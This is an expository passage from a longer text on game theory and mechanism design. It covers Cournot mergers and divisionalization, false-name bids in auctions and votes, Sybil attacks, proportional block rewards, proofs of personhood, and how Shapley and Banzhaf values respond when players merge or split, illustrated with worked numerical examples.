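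The gap between the two columns is surprising, because extinction is also a kind of reachability. A type appears if at least one line of descent reaches it, while a population becomes extinct only if every line dies out. Etessami and colleagues found a fast algorithm for deciding whether a type is certain to appear. A similar algorithm for deciding whether extinction is certain would resolve two major open problems.

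## Firms that create their own competitors

When a company opens a second outlet near its first, the second takes some of the first's customers, but the company can still gain if the new outlet takes enough customers from other companies. Economists study this with the Cournot model, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In this model, creating a competitor often increases a firm's profit, while merging with one often reduces it.

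### Profits in a Cournot market

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the price is 1 minus total output and production is free. If the other firms produce *Y* in total, a firm that produces *q* earns *q*(1 − *Y* − *q*). Its earnings are largest when *q* is (1 − *Y*)/2, which makes the price (1 − *Y*)/2 as well. So in equilibrium, each firm's output equals the price.

With *n* firms, this means 1 − *nq* = *q*, so each firm produces 1/(*n* + 1), sells at a price of 1/(*n* + 1), and earns 1/(*n* + 1)². Total profit is 0.25 with one firm, 0.222 with two, and 0.188 with three.

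### Why most mergers lose money

Suppose two of three firms merge. Before the merger each firm earns 1/16, or 0.0625, so the two earn 0.125 together. Afterwards two firms remain and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111, which is more than the outsider earned before but less than the merging firms earned together.

This result is known as the merger paradox. It seems odd because the merged firm could produce what its two parts produced before, a total of 1/2. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, explain why it won't. If the outsider kept its output at 1/4, the merged firm would maximize its profit, at 0.141, by cutting its output to 3/8. But the outsider responds to the cut by expanding, and they end up producing 1/3 each. The merged firm gains 0.016 from cutting its output but loses 0.030 from the outsider's expansion.

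If *k* of *n* firms merge, the merged firm earns 1/(*n* − *k* + 2)², while its members earned *k*/(*n* + 1)² before. Salant and colleagues prove that the merger always loses money if less than 80 per cent of the firms take part. At exactly 80 per cent, it breaks even in a market of five firms, where four firms earn 4/36 before the merger and 1/9 after it. The required share is higher in markets of other sizes:

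| Firms in the market | Smallest merger that makes money |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 92 |

In a market of 2,500 firms, even a merger of 2,450 of them (98 per cent) can lose money. The journal version, *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983), presents these losses as an overlooked implication of the usual way of modelling mergers.

A profitable merger may still not happen, because each firm may prefer to let the others merge. In the five-firm market, when four firms merge, their combined profit stays the same, while the outsider's quadruples from 1/36 to 1/9. Creane and Davidson's *Multidivisional Firms, Internal Competition and the Merger Paradox* reports that Kamien and Zang (1990) let firms bid for one another and found that, with a straight-line demand curve like the one used here, mergers occurred only in markets with two firms.

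### Cost savings and price competition

These calculations assume that merging saves no costs. If the merged firm can close a plant and save its fixed cost, a merger of two firms out of three raises their joint profit when the saving exceeds 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72, or about 0.014. Salant and colleagues point out that the saving may be too small. Mergers are also more profitable if the cost of an extra unit rises with a plant's output. The merged firm can then produce more cheaply by spreading its output over several plants, and outsiders may expand less because expansion costs them more.

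The result also depends on firms choosing quantities. If they choose prices instead, outsiders may respond to a merged firm's price increase by raising their own prices. Creane and Davidson report that mergers always benefit the merging firms in the price-setting model of Deneckere and Davidson (1985), although outsiders gain more.

Creane and Davidson propose that the merged firm keep its parts as competing divisions and let some of them choose their output first. If two of four firms merge in this way, the first division produces 1/3, knowing that the second will see this and cut back. The second division and both outsiders produce 1/6 each. The merged firm earns 0.083, compared with the 0.080 that its parts earned before, while each outsider's profit falls from 0.040 to 0.028. The outsiders cannot see what the first division produces, but they know how the merged firm is organised and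 can work it out. Four units still choose their own output, so the merger reduces the number of owners but not the number of players.

### An owner who can split

*On the competitive effects of divisionalization* (Corchón and González-Maestre, 2000) describes setting up independent divisions as a merger in reverse. In the three-firm example, if two owners have one firm each and one of them sets up a second division, that owner's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.125.

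The game has two stages. Owners first choose how many divisions to have, and then every division chooses its output. Each division maximises its own profit, while each owner wants to maximise the total profit of its divisions, which is a lineage objective.

In *Divide and conquer*, Polasky (1992) analyses a market in which only one firm can split. It chooses to split, and the outcome is the same as if it could commit to an output before its rivals chose theirs. Against one undivided rival, for example, the firm creates two divisions, which produce 1/2 between them, and the rival produces 1/4. A firm that could commit first would also choose 1/2. An undivided firm could announce 1/2, but its rival would not believe it, because the firm would want to cut back to 3/8 if the rival produced 1/4.

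Now suppose both owners can split, and divisions cost nothing. An owner with *d* divisions, whose rival has *e*, earns

*d*/(*d* + *e* + 1)².

Another division gives the owner a larger share of the market but lowers the profit of every division. The two effects balance when *d* + *e* + 1 = 2*d*, which gives *d* = *e* + 1. The best reply is therefore always one division more than the rival has, as Bru, Fauli-Oller and Ordóñez-de-Haro (2024), in *Divisionalization in vertical structures*, also note. Two owners cannot each have one more than the other, so there is no equilibrium with finite numbers of divisions. If they take turns to reply, the market develops like this:

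| Divisions of owner 1 and owner 2 | Price | Profit of owner 1 | Profit of owner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.047 |

As the number of competitors grows, the price approaches the cost of production, which is zero here. Even with only two owners, the result is that of perfect competition, in which no seller can influence the price. In a version of Polasky's model where firms take turns changing their structure over many periods, the number of competitors can instead rise and fall in cycles.

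### How general the result is

*Oligopolistic Competition Among Groups* (Corchón, 1991) showed in two examples that owners who can freely create firms bring about perfect competition, provided the cost per unit does not depend on output. One example has a straight-line demand curve, and in the other buyers spend the same total amount at any price.

Lambertini and Pignataro (2019) point out in *On the Social (Sub)Optimality of Divisionalization under Product Differentiation* that the second example does not determine the number of divisions when there are only two owners. If buyers spend 1 in total, an owner with *d* divisions whose rival has *e* earns *d*/(*d* + *e*)². The best reply is to match the rival's number, so one division each is an equilibrium, and so is ten each. With three owners, each wants as many divisions as the other two have together, so there is again no finite equilibrium.

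Corchón and González-Maestre extend the result to other demand curves. Let *p*(*z*) be the price at total output *z*, and measure the curvature of demand by −*z* *p*″(*z*)/*p*′(*z*), which is 0 for a straight line and 2 when buyers' total spending is constant. They prove that *k* owners bring about perfect competition if this measure never exceeds

(*k* − 2)(*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1).

The limit is 0 for two owners, 2 for three and about 3.3 for four, so more strongly curved demand requires more owners.

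### When divisions are costly

Setting up a division costs money because it needs offices and managers. In Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996), *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, owners pay for each competing unit they create, and the units then choose how much to produce. Each owner still creates such units in equilibrium, which lowers profits but makes society as a whole better off.

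Suppose each division costs 0.008. An owner's profit after these costs is:

| Own divisions | Rival has 1 | Rival has 2 | Rival has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1031 | 0.0545 | 0.0320 |
| 2 | **0.1090** | **0.0640** | **0.0396** |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 0.0593 | 0.0372 |
| 4 | 0.0791 | 0.0496 | 0.0305 |

If both owners have two divisions, each earns 0.0640. If one owner changes its number of divisions while the other keeps two, it earns 0.0545 with one, 0.0593 with three and 0.0496 with four. Further divisions reduce profit even before their cost is deducted, and an owner with no divisions earns nothing. Two divisions each is therefore an equilibrium. It is the only one in which owners do not randomise, because the best reply is never more than two divisions, and the best reply to one division is two.

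Each owner would earn 0.1031 if both kept one division. But each earns more with two divisions, whether the rival has one or two, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Lambertini and Pignataro, who let owners choose between one and two divisions, show that this happens with identical products whenever a division costs less than 1/72. A merger of two firms out of three has to save the same amount. If a division costs between 1/72 and 0.0175, one division each and two each are both equilibria. At higher costs, both owners keep one.

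A higher cost per division can therefore make owners richer. If a division costs 0.02 instead of 0.008, each owner keeps one division and earns 0.091 instead of 0.064. Bru and colleagues report the same effect in Baye and colleagues' model.

When each owner creates two divisions, the price buyers pay falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Baye and colleagues prove that, with straight-line demand and costs, two owners create the number of divisions that is best for society. In the example, total benefits to buyers and owners are highest with four divisions, at 0.448, compared with 0.445 with three and 0.446 with five. More than two owners create too many divisions. Three owners would also create two each, and total benefits with six divisions would be only 0.442.

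An entry cost can reverse the benefit to buyers. Suppose there are two potential owners, each of whom can create up to ten divisions for free. If both enter, each creates ten and earns 10/441, or about 0.023. With an entry cost of 0.02, both enter and the price is about 0.05. With an entry cost of 0.03, only one enters, keeps a single division, and charges 0.50. Corchón and González-Maestre prove more generally that as the limit on divisions rises and the entry cost falls towards zero, the market may approach perfect competition or keep only a few sellers, depending on which changes faster.

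Other features of a market can stop owners from creating ever more divisions, even if divisions cost nothing to create. Bru and colleagues consider two owners whose divisions buy an input from a dominant supplier under secret contracts. A division that rejects the supplier's terms can turn to a more expensive source. Adding divisions lowers the price of the final product, which makes the expensive source less useful to each division and lets the supplier keep more of the profit. If the expensive source's extra cost is 8 per cent of the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the dominant supplier's cost, each owner creates just two divisions. If it is at least 22 per cent, neither owner splits.

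In *Allocating cost reducing investments over competing divisions* (Tesoriere, 2007), owners can invest in making their divisions more efficient. If such investment is cheap enough, they may keep a single division, because a new one would compete too strongly with the others.

### What the rival has to believe

An owner gains from splitting only if the rival expects the divisions to compete with each other and therefore produces less. Suppose an owner has two divisions and the rival has one. Before the cost of the divisions, the owner earns:

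| The rival expects the two divisions to | They compete | They coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Compete, so it produces 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| Act as one firm, so it produces 1/3 | 0.099 | 0.111 |

Whatever the rival expects, the owner earns more if the divisions coordinate. A rival who thinks the owner can make them coordinate will therefore expect coordination and will produce 1/3 itself. The owner then acts as a single firm and earns 0.111, the same as without the second division. If each division costs 0.008, the owner nets 0.095, less than the 0.103 it would net with one division.

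The rival also has to know that the divisions exist. If it thinks it faces one firm when two divisions are competing, the owner earns only 0.099. A hidden duplicate can be useful in an auction, but in this market it lowers the owner's profit. Copies that are sure to act as one would not help either, since a rival who knew this would treat them as one firm.

The owner therefore has to give up control in a way that rivals can see. An obedient child would be useless to its owner here, whereas a parent in the fluid game simply cannot count on obedience. Salant and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which executives assign plants to managers but cannot influence how much the managers produce. In Creane and Davidson's model, managers are paid according to the profit of their own division. An owner can also use outside firms. Corchón and González-Maestre note that their model fits a patent holder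 who decides how many sellers may use the patent, as long as the holder receives a share of each seller's profit.

Some companies run businesses that compete with each other. Creane and Davidson describe two Marriott hotels of different brands in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that share a car park, with a third Marriott brand less than a quarter of a mile away. They argue that the brands are not simply aimed at different customers, because all three offer similar rooms at similar prices. Corchón and González-Maestre suggest that their theory could explain why fast-food companies have so many outlets. Because the Cournot model's predictions are so extreme, they also consider that it may deal badly with divisions. The hotels show that an owner may let its businesses compete, but a test of the theory would need to check whether rivals offer fewer rooms as a result.

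## One participant under several names

In an auction or a vote, a participant can benefit from a second identity because nobody knows who owns it, whereas a Cournot firm benefits from a second division only if its rivals know about it. The organisers of an online auction can't tell whether two accounts belong to one person or two. Their rules treat each account as a player, but a participant with several accounts bids according to their combined payoff.

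Yokoo's *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* uses the term "false-name bid" for a bid under a fictitious name, such as an extra e-mail address. A set of rules is false-name-proof if no participant can gain by using more than one identity. In computer networks, the same trick is called a Sybil attack, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

### How two names can pay less than one

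The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction sells several items at once. Bidders report what each item or combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive. If everyone uses one identity, nobody can gain by misreporting, and the items go to the people who value them most.

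Suppose a bidder values each of two items at 6, and a rival values only the pair, at 8. If the bidder uses one name, it wins both items. It pays 8, the value the rival would have gotten from the pair if the bidder had stayed out, and gains 12 − 8 = 4.

Now the bidder registers as X and Y, and each name bids 6 for a different item. The two names win again. Without X, the auctioneer would have given the pair to the rival, for a value of 8. With X, the other bidders get a value of only 6, all of it Y's, so X pays 8 − 6 = 2. Y also pays 2. The bidder pays 4 in total and gains 8.

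It can do even better by bidding 8 under each name. Y's bid for one item then equals the rival's bid for the pair, so the others would do no better without X, and X pays nothing. The same reasoning applies to Y, so both items are free. A bidder who values each item at only 1 could win in the same way, and the items would go to someone who values the pair at 2 instead of to the rival, who values it at 8.

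The rival's preferences make this possible. If the rival valued each item separately at 4, the bidder would pay 8 in total whether it used one name or two. The auctioneer cannot simply charge X and Y more, because two real people who each wanted one item would have sent the same bids.

### Why no auction escapes the problem

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always be efficient, meaning that it always gives the items to those who value them most. The numbers above are enough to show why, for auctions that never charge a winner more than its bid and pay losers nothing:

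1. Suppose X and Y are real people who value one item each at 6, and the rival values the pair at 8. An efficient auction gives X and Y the items. If X had bid just over 2, the two bids would still have added up to more than 8, and X would have won and paid just over 2 at most. The auction therefore can't charge X more than about 2 for a bid of 6, or X would bid less. The same holds for Y.
2. A single bidder who values each item at 6 could pose as X and Y and pay about 4. A false-name-proof auction therefore can't charge it more than that under its own name.
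3. A bidder who values each item at 3 should lose to the rival, because 6 is less than 8. But if it claims to value each at 6, it gets both for about 4 and gains 2. So it lies, and the auction is not efficient.

The simplest false-name-proof alternative is to sell everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. A bidder then gains nothing by using several names to bid on single items. Unfortunately, the rule also prevents real people who each want one item from combining their bids. If X and Y are separate bidders, the rival wins the pair with a bid of 8, although X and Y together value the items at 12. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara designed a more flexible method, the LDS protocol, in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000). It also resists false names and doesn't guarantee efficiency, but in their simulations it produced more total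 value than the single bundle did.

### Votes that hardly count

False names are an even greater problem for voting, where there are no payments to discourage them. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), by Vincent Conitzer, considers rules under which no voter ever benefits from casting extra votes or from staying away. It characterises all such rules that are also neutral, meaning that they treat the alternatives alike. Every one of them works like this:

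- With some fixed probability, the rule picks an alternative at random and ignores the votes.
- Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random. If all voters prefer the same one, that one wins. If they disagree, or nobody has voted, a fair coin decides.

Extra votes are useless under such a rule because a single vote can break unanimity and further votes can't restore it. The drawback is that votes hardly affect the outcome. Suppose 100 people choose between two alternatives. If all of them prefer the first, it can win for certain. If one person disagrees, its chance drops to 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if 99 people disagreed. With ten alternatives, even a unanimous favourite wins at most one time in five, because it has to be in the random pair. Under majority rule, the 99 would win against a lone dissenter, but the dissenter could open 99 more accounts and outvote them.

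Rules that do not use chance face a stronger limit. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) show that if voters may rank the alternatives in any strict order, no such rule can resist both extra votes and abstention and also be neutral, which means treating all alternatives alike. Resistance to both also implies anonymity, so the result depends only on the votes, not on who cast them. If one voter prefers *a* and another prefers *b*, a neutral and anonymous rule cannot choose between them without chance. A group could instead favour one alternative, for example by keeping the present arrangement unless everyone votes to change it. Extra votes don't help under that rule, but any voter can block a change.

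These results assume that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) drops that assumption. A simple example shows how much a cost can matter. Suppose there are two alternatives, each voter values a win at 1, the first vote is free and each extra vote costs 0.01. The leading alternative wins with probability 1/2 plus 0.01 for each vote in its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Voters gain nothing by casting extra votes, because each one raises the probability of a win by at most 0.01, which is worth no more than the vote costs. A majority of 75 to 25 still always wins. If extra votes cost less, a rule of this type has to respond less to each vote. For example, if software cut the cost of an extra vote to 0.0001, an alternative would need a lead of 5,000 votes instead of 50 to be certain of winning.

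### When the others know roughly how many there should be

An extra identity also becomes risky if the others can notice that there are too many identities. Afek, Rafaeli and Sulamy (2017), in *Cheating by Duplication*, study this in computer networks whose members carry out a joint task, such as choosing a leader. Each agent values one particular result at 1 and every other result at 0. An agent with two connections can pose as agent X on one and agent Y on the other. Any agent that detects this aborts the task, which leaves everyone with 0.

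Cooperative agents can count themselves by passing a message around the network and collecting the replies. Selfish agents can't rely on that count because some replies may come from duplicates, so they need to know something about the size of the network, *n*, before they start.

Suppose each agent wants to be the leader, and the procedure gives every identity the same chance. If an agent thinks the group is equally likely to have 4 or 5 agents, its chance under one name is the average of 1/4 and 1/5, or 0.225. With two names, its chance is 2/5 if there are 4 agents. If there are 5, the others count six identities, which they know is impossible, and abort. Its overall chance with two names is therefore 0.2, so it stays honest. But if 4, 5 and 6 agents are equally likely, a second name raises its chance from 0.206 to 0.244.

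*The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* (Afek, Mansour and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition for deterring second names: the largest possible network size may exceed the smallest by at most one. Even a difference of one can be too much if smaller networks are more likely than larger ones. When size 4 has probability 5/8 and size 5 has probability 3/8, an agent's expected payoff is 0.25 with a second name and 0.231 without one.

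Other tasks require agents to know less about the size of the network. In knowledge sharing, all agents must arrive at the same result, which depends on a private input from each of them. A cheater with many names could learn the result before the others and then change some of its inputs. In a ring-shaped network, agents can guard against this by splitting each input into two coded halves and sending them in opposite directions. To succeed, a cheater then needs more names than there are real agents in the ring, counting itself. Suppose the ring has at least 10 agents and everyone knows that it has at most 19. Even in a ring of 10, the cheater would need at least 11 names. With the nine honest agents, the ring would then appear to have at least 20 agents, so the cheater is sure to be caught.

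A shared coin toss is a special case with only two possible results. Suppose the number of agents is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 100. A cheater's best plan is to use 51 names, which gives it control of the toss if there are 50 agents or fewer and gets it caught otherwise. This plan succeeds with probability 0.49, slightly less than an honest agent's 0.5 chance of getting its preferred result. With ten possible results, an honest agent would succeed only one time in ten, so cheating would be the better choice.

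| Task | Equilibrium if all sizes from α to β are equally likely | Equilibrium with no upper limit on size |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a leader | Only if β ≤ α + 1 | No |
| Share knowledge in a ring, any number of results | If β ≤ 2α − 1 | No |
| Toss a shared coin in a ring | Always | No |
| Colour a ring so that neighbours differ | Always | Unknown |
| Divide an even ring into two equal groups | Always | Yes |

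The 2017 version claimed to prove that colouring has no equilibrium without an upper limit, but the 2019 version lists this as an open question.

All these equilibria depend on the threat to abort. Afek and colleagues assume that an agent who detects cheating will abort even if it would do better by continuing. They acknowledge that this is weaker than a full account of rational behaviour. As with the threat to spawn in a fluid game, a rational agent may not carry out the threat.

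### Auctions that hide the number of bidders

Sellers can use false names too. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2026) analyses auctions of one item with an unknown number of buyers, where both the seller and the buyers can create extra bidders for free. Zeng cites an estimate that fake bidders made up about 9 per cent of bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions and appeared in 22 per cent of the listings.

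Zeng mainly distinguishes "lit" auctions, which reveal the number of bidders, from "dark" ones, which conceal it. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a lit auction, a buyer with a value of 0.8 bids 0.40 if there are two bidders and 0.53 if there are three. A seller with two real buyers can therefore add a fake bidder who never wins and collect a third more. In a dark auction, adding fake bidders has no effect. If the number of real buyers is Poisson with mean 2, the same buyer bids about 0.40 however many fake bidders the seller adds.

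Buyers can also exploit a lit auction if everyone has to pay their bid, win or lose. A buyer with a value of 0.5 then bids 0.125 against one opponent but only 0.083 against two, because winning is less likely. A buyer can therefore make weak rivals bid less by adding a fake bidder who bids nothing.

Zeng also describes a trick that works even when the number of bidders is hidden. Suppose a public body invites sealed offers and lets the three cheapest suppliers compete in a second round, which starts from the lowest offer. The supplier with the lowest costs offers 85 under its own name and two others, filling all three places. The extra names then withdraw, and the supplier wins the contract at 85. If the next-best supplier, which could have gone as low as 60, had reached the second round, competition would have brought the price down to 60.

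The main theorems concern sellers who may know the buyers' values when they place false bids. If a lit auction would maximise revenue in the absence of false names, it cannot both resist such a seller and ensure that no buyer pays more than the item is worth to them. It also cannot resist both such a seller and buyers with false names. A dark first-price auction with the right minimum bid meets all three conditions, and is essentially the only revenue-maximising dark auction that does. These results assume that any number of buyers is possible and that their values are drawn independently from a suitably regular distribution.

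If the seller reveals the number of bidders, its best option under slightly stricter conditions is to post a fixed price. With an average of two buyers, as above, the best fixed price is about 0.60 and brings in 0.33 on average, about a tenth less than the 0.37 from the best dark auction. False bidders can't change the fixed price because it doesn't respond to competition, but this is also why it brings in less revenue.

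Buyers in a lit auction might learn to distrust the announced number. A further theorem of Zeng's covers this case. For any equilibrium outcome that buyers and sellers reach when they use false names, some dark auction can produce the same outcome without giving them a reason to use them.

### Counting resources instead of names

Another approach is to ignore names and count something that participants cannot multiply by registering twice. Bitcoin, for example, gives a fixed reward for each new block of transactions to the first computer, or "miner", that solves a puzzle by guessing. A miner's chance of winning is its share of the total hash rate, which is the number of guesses made per second.

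Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which other ways of dividing the reward are possible. They consider rules that turn any list of hash rates into a list of expected rewards, none of them negative, and impose four axioms:

- Symmetry: rewards depend on hash rates and not on names.
- Strong budget balance: the rewards always add up to the whole amount.
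- Sybil-proofness: a miner cannot raise its total expected reward by dividing its hash rate, or part of it, among several identities.
- Weak collusion-proofness: if several miners combine into one, with at most their joint hash rate, and share its reward in proportion to what each had, at least one of them does not gain.

If miners care only about their expected reward, payment in proportion to hash rate is the only rule that satisfies all four. Suppose one miner has a hash rate of 4 and another has 1. If the larger miner splits into four identities of 1 each, there are five equal identities. By symmetry and budget balance, each gets 1/5, so the four together get 0.80 under any rule. The large miner's reward under one name depends on the rule:

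| Rule | One identity | Four identities | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each identity | 0.50 | 0.80 | Splitting |
| In proportion to the square root of hash rate | 0.67 | 0.80 | Splitting |
| In proportion to hash rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |
| In proportion to the square of hash rate | 0.94 | 0.80 | Combining |

Any figure below 0.80 violates Sybil-proofness, and any figure above 0.80 gives four small miners a reason to combine. Chen and colleagues extend this argument to any list of hash rates by splitting one large miner at a time. The argument also depends on the requirement to pay out the whole reward. If the organisers may keep part of it, they could, for instance, pay everyone half of the proportional share.

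The theorem fails if miners dislike risk and the whole reward goes to one of them at random. Then no rule that pays anything satisfies symmetry, Sybil-proofness and weak collusion-proofness, even if the organisers can keep part of the reward. Suppose the value of a reward to a miner is its square root, and two miners each have a 10 per cent chance of winning 1. Alone, each has an expected value of 0.10. If they pool their machines and share the prize, each has a 20 per cent chance of receiving 1/2, for an expected value of 0.14. Most Bitcoin miners belong to pools. Chen and colleagues show that the proportional rule satisfies all four axioms again if the system pays each miner a fixed fraction of every reward instead of holding a lottery.

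Under the proportional rule, nobody has to know how many participants there are, because each participant's reward depends only on its own hash rate and the total. The scheduler that gave every instance of a program an equal share of machine time let a session get more time by forking. If it instead shared time in proportion to what each session had paid, forking would only divide the session's share among its instances.

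The rule also treats participants unequally. Symmetry guarantees equal rewards only to miners with equal hash rates, and someone with four times as many machines gets four times the reward. That may be acceptable for dividing income from machines, but it is harder to defend in a vote. If votes were proportional to money, one person with 51 per cent of the money could outvote everyone else.

### Proofs of personhood

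Equal votes require a way to count people. A proof of personhood is a credential that each person can obtain only once, ideally without revealing their identity to the services that accept it. An AI system that can open a thousand accounts would still need a thousand people to get a credential for each one.

Somebody has to check that nobody receives two credentials, for instance by comparing passports or eye scans, and a dishonest issuer could invent as many people as it liked. People can also lend or sell their credentials, so a bidder can still get a false name by paying for one. In the VCG example, a second name can raise the bidder's gain from 4 to 12 because both items are then free, so the bidder would pay up to 8 to borrow a credential.

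A credential also shows only that a person is behind an account, not who makes the decisions. If a thousand people let the same AI model vote for them, all thousand credentials are valid, but a single policy determines the votes.

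## Coalitions whose members merge or split

False names can also change how players in a coalitional game divide their joint earnings. Most research on coalition formation is about how a fixed set of players forms groups, but a smaller body of work covers games in which players can merge or split before they divide the earnings.

### Forming groups from a fixed set

In a hedonic game, each player ranks the groups it could belong to and cares about nothing else. An outcome is a partition, which puts every player in exactly one group. A partition is core-stable if no set of players would all prefer to leave and form a group of their own.

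Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo can play music alone, in duos or as a trio. Each likes any duo better than the trio, and the trio better than playing alone. Ann most wants to play with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Cleo with Ann. No partition is core-stable. If Ann and Ben form a duo, Ben would rather play with Cleo, and Cleo would rather play with Ben than alone. The other duos break up in the same way, and any two players would leave the trio, or give up playing alone, to form a duo. But if Cleo starts to like Ben best, Ben and Cleo form a stable duo, because both have their first choice and neither would leave to join Ann.

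In a partition function game, the worth of a group also depends on how everyone else is grouped. In the Cournot market with three firms, for example, a firm on its own earns 1/16 if the other two compete and 1/9 if they merge. A characteristic function can't record this difference because it assigns only one number to the lone firm. When worth depends on the other groups, a definition of stability must also specify what a departing group expects the others to do.

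These models regroup players but don't create or fuse them. Ann, Ben and Cleo remain three players with three rankings, whichever coalitions they form. Ray and Vohra (2025) also keep the set of individuals fixed when they extend Nash's theory of bargaining to groups in which smaller coalitions can walk away.

### One shareholder or two

The Shapley value is a widely used rule for dividing the worth of a coalition. Each player receives the worth it adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

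Suppose a company earns 1 if enough votes support a plan. Shareholder L has two votes, and A and B have one each. Whoever brings the total up to the quota adds 1, and the others add nothing:

| Order of joining | Decisive player if the quota is 3 | Decisive player if the quota is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| L, A, B | A | B |
| L, B, A | B | A |
| A, L, B | **L** | B |
| B, L, A | **L** | A |
| A, B, L | **L** | **L** |
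| B, A, L | **L** | **L** |

L is decisive in four of the six orders if the quota is 3, so its Shapley value is 2/3. With a quota of 4, it is decisive in two orders, so its value is 1/3.

Suppose L splits into L1 and L2, with one vote each, and cares about their joint payoff. All four players now have one vote. The third to join is decisive if the quota is 3, and the fourth if it is 4. Under either quota, each player is decisive in six of the 24 possible orders and gets 1/4, so L gets 1/2 in total. Splitting lowers L's payoff from 2/3 to 1/2 if the quota is 3 and raises it from 1/3 to 1/2 if the quota is 4.

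The difference comes from who can block the plan. With a quota of 3, L is the only shareholder with a veto, because A and B have just two votes between them. After the split, any three of the four players can pass the plan, so nobody has a veto. With a quota of 4, everyone has a veto, and splitting gives L a second one.

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) point out in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that political parties can do the same thing by splitting before an election, and internet users can do it by adding a false name.

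### Rules that resist one change but not the other

The problem with the quota of 4 arises under every rule that ignores players' names and pays out the whole worth, not only the Shapley value. All players are equally necessary at that quota, so such a rule must give three players 1/3 each and four players 1/4 each. A shareholder who splits into two therefore raises their total from 1/3 to 1/2.

In *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) call a rule merging-proof if no group of players gains by becoming one player, and splitting-proof if no player gains by becoming several. They prove that no rule that ignores players' names can be both, even if every player can earn something alone.

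Equal division is merging-proof, because two players who merge get one share instead of two. A rule that gives everything to whichever player can earn the most alone is splitting-proof if every player can earn something alone. Knudsen and Østerdal present it as splitting-proof more generally, but it fails in the vote with a quota of 4. Nobody can earn anything alone in that vote, so all the players tie, the rule divides the worth equally, and a player can gain by splitting.

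Neither rule accounts for what players could earn by leaving. An allocation is in the core if no coalition could earn more on its own than its members receive. With a quota of 3, the only core allocation gives L everything. If B received anything, L and A would together get less than the 1 they could earn without B, and the same argument applies to A. If A and B merge, neither L nor the merged player can earn anything without the other, so a rule that ignores players' names must give each of them 1/2. The merger raises the joint payoff of A and B from 0 to 1/2. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no rule that ignores names and always picks a core allocation when one exists is merging-proof or splitting-proof.

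Profitable merging and splitting are easier to prevent in convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller one inside it. The Dutta-Ray rule, which picks the most equal allocation in the core, is merging-proof in these games. A different core rule is splitting-proof if every player can earn something alone.

Even in convex games, the Shapley value can reward players for merging or for splitting. Suppose there are four players, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has one member, 3 if it has two, 6 if it has three and 9 if it has all four. Each player gets 2.25, so two players get 4.5 in total, but they get 4.67 if they merge. Now suppose there are only three players, and coalitions of one, two and three are worth 1, 2 and 6. Two players who merge get 3.5, but they would get 2 each if they split again.

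When the list of players is fixed, no coalition can raise its total Shapley payoff by lowering its own worth or by moving worth among its subgroups, as Basteck and Huettner (2023) show in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*. The Shapley value is the only rule with this immunity that also distributes all the available worth, treats identical players alike and gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing.

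### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value counts coalitions instead of orders. In a vote, a player's value is the share of coalitions of the other players that lose without that player and win with it. If the quota is 3, L turns three of the four coalitions of A and B into winners, so its value is 3/4. After the split, L1 and L2 each turn three of eight coalitions into winners, so each has a value of 3/8, and together they still have 3/4.

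This is true of any split in two. Suppose a coalition of the other players loses without L and wins with it. If L's two parts, L1 and L2, join one after the other, exactly one of them makes the coalition win, whichever joins first. Counting both orders, each coalition in which L was decisive therefore gives the parts two decisive steps between them. But each part also has twice as many coalitions to join as L had, because the other part may or may not already be a member, so the joint value stays the same.

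Knudsen and Østerdal report that Lehrer used a condition of this kind in 1988 to characterise the Banzhaf value. Under his condition, two players never lose by merging.

The result covers only mergers of two players. With a quota of 4 and the original three shareholders, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. If two merge, their joint value is still 1/2, but the third player's value rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If all three merge, their joint value rises from 3/4 to 1.

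Since the total can vary in this way, the values don't directly divide a fixed sum. The Banzhaf index solves this by scaling them to add up to 1, but it is no longer immune to splitting. L's payoff, or the joint payoff of its two parts, is then:

| Rule | Quota 3, whole | Quota 3, split | Quota 4, whole | Quota 4, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
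| Banzhaf index | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

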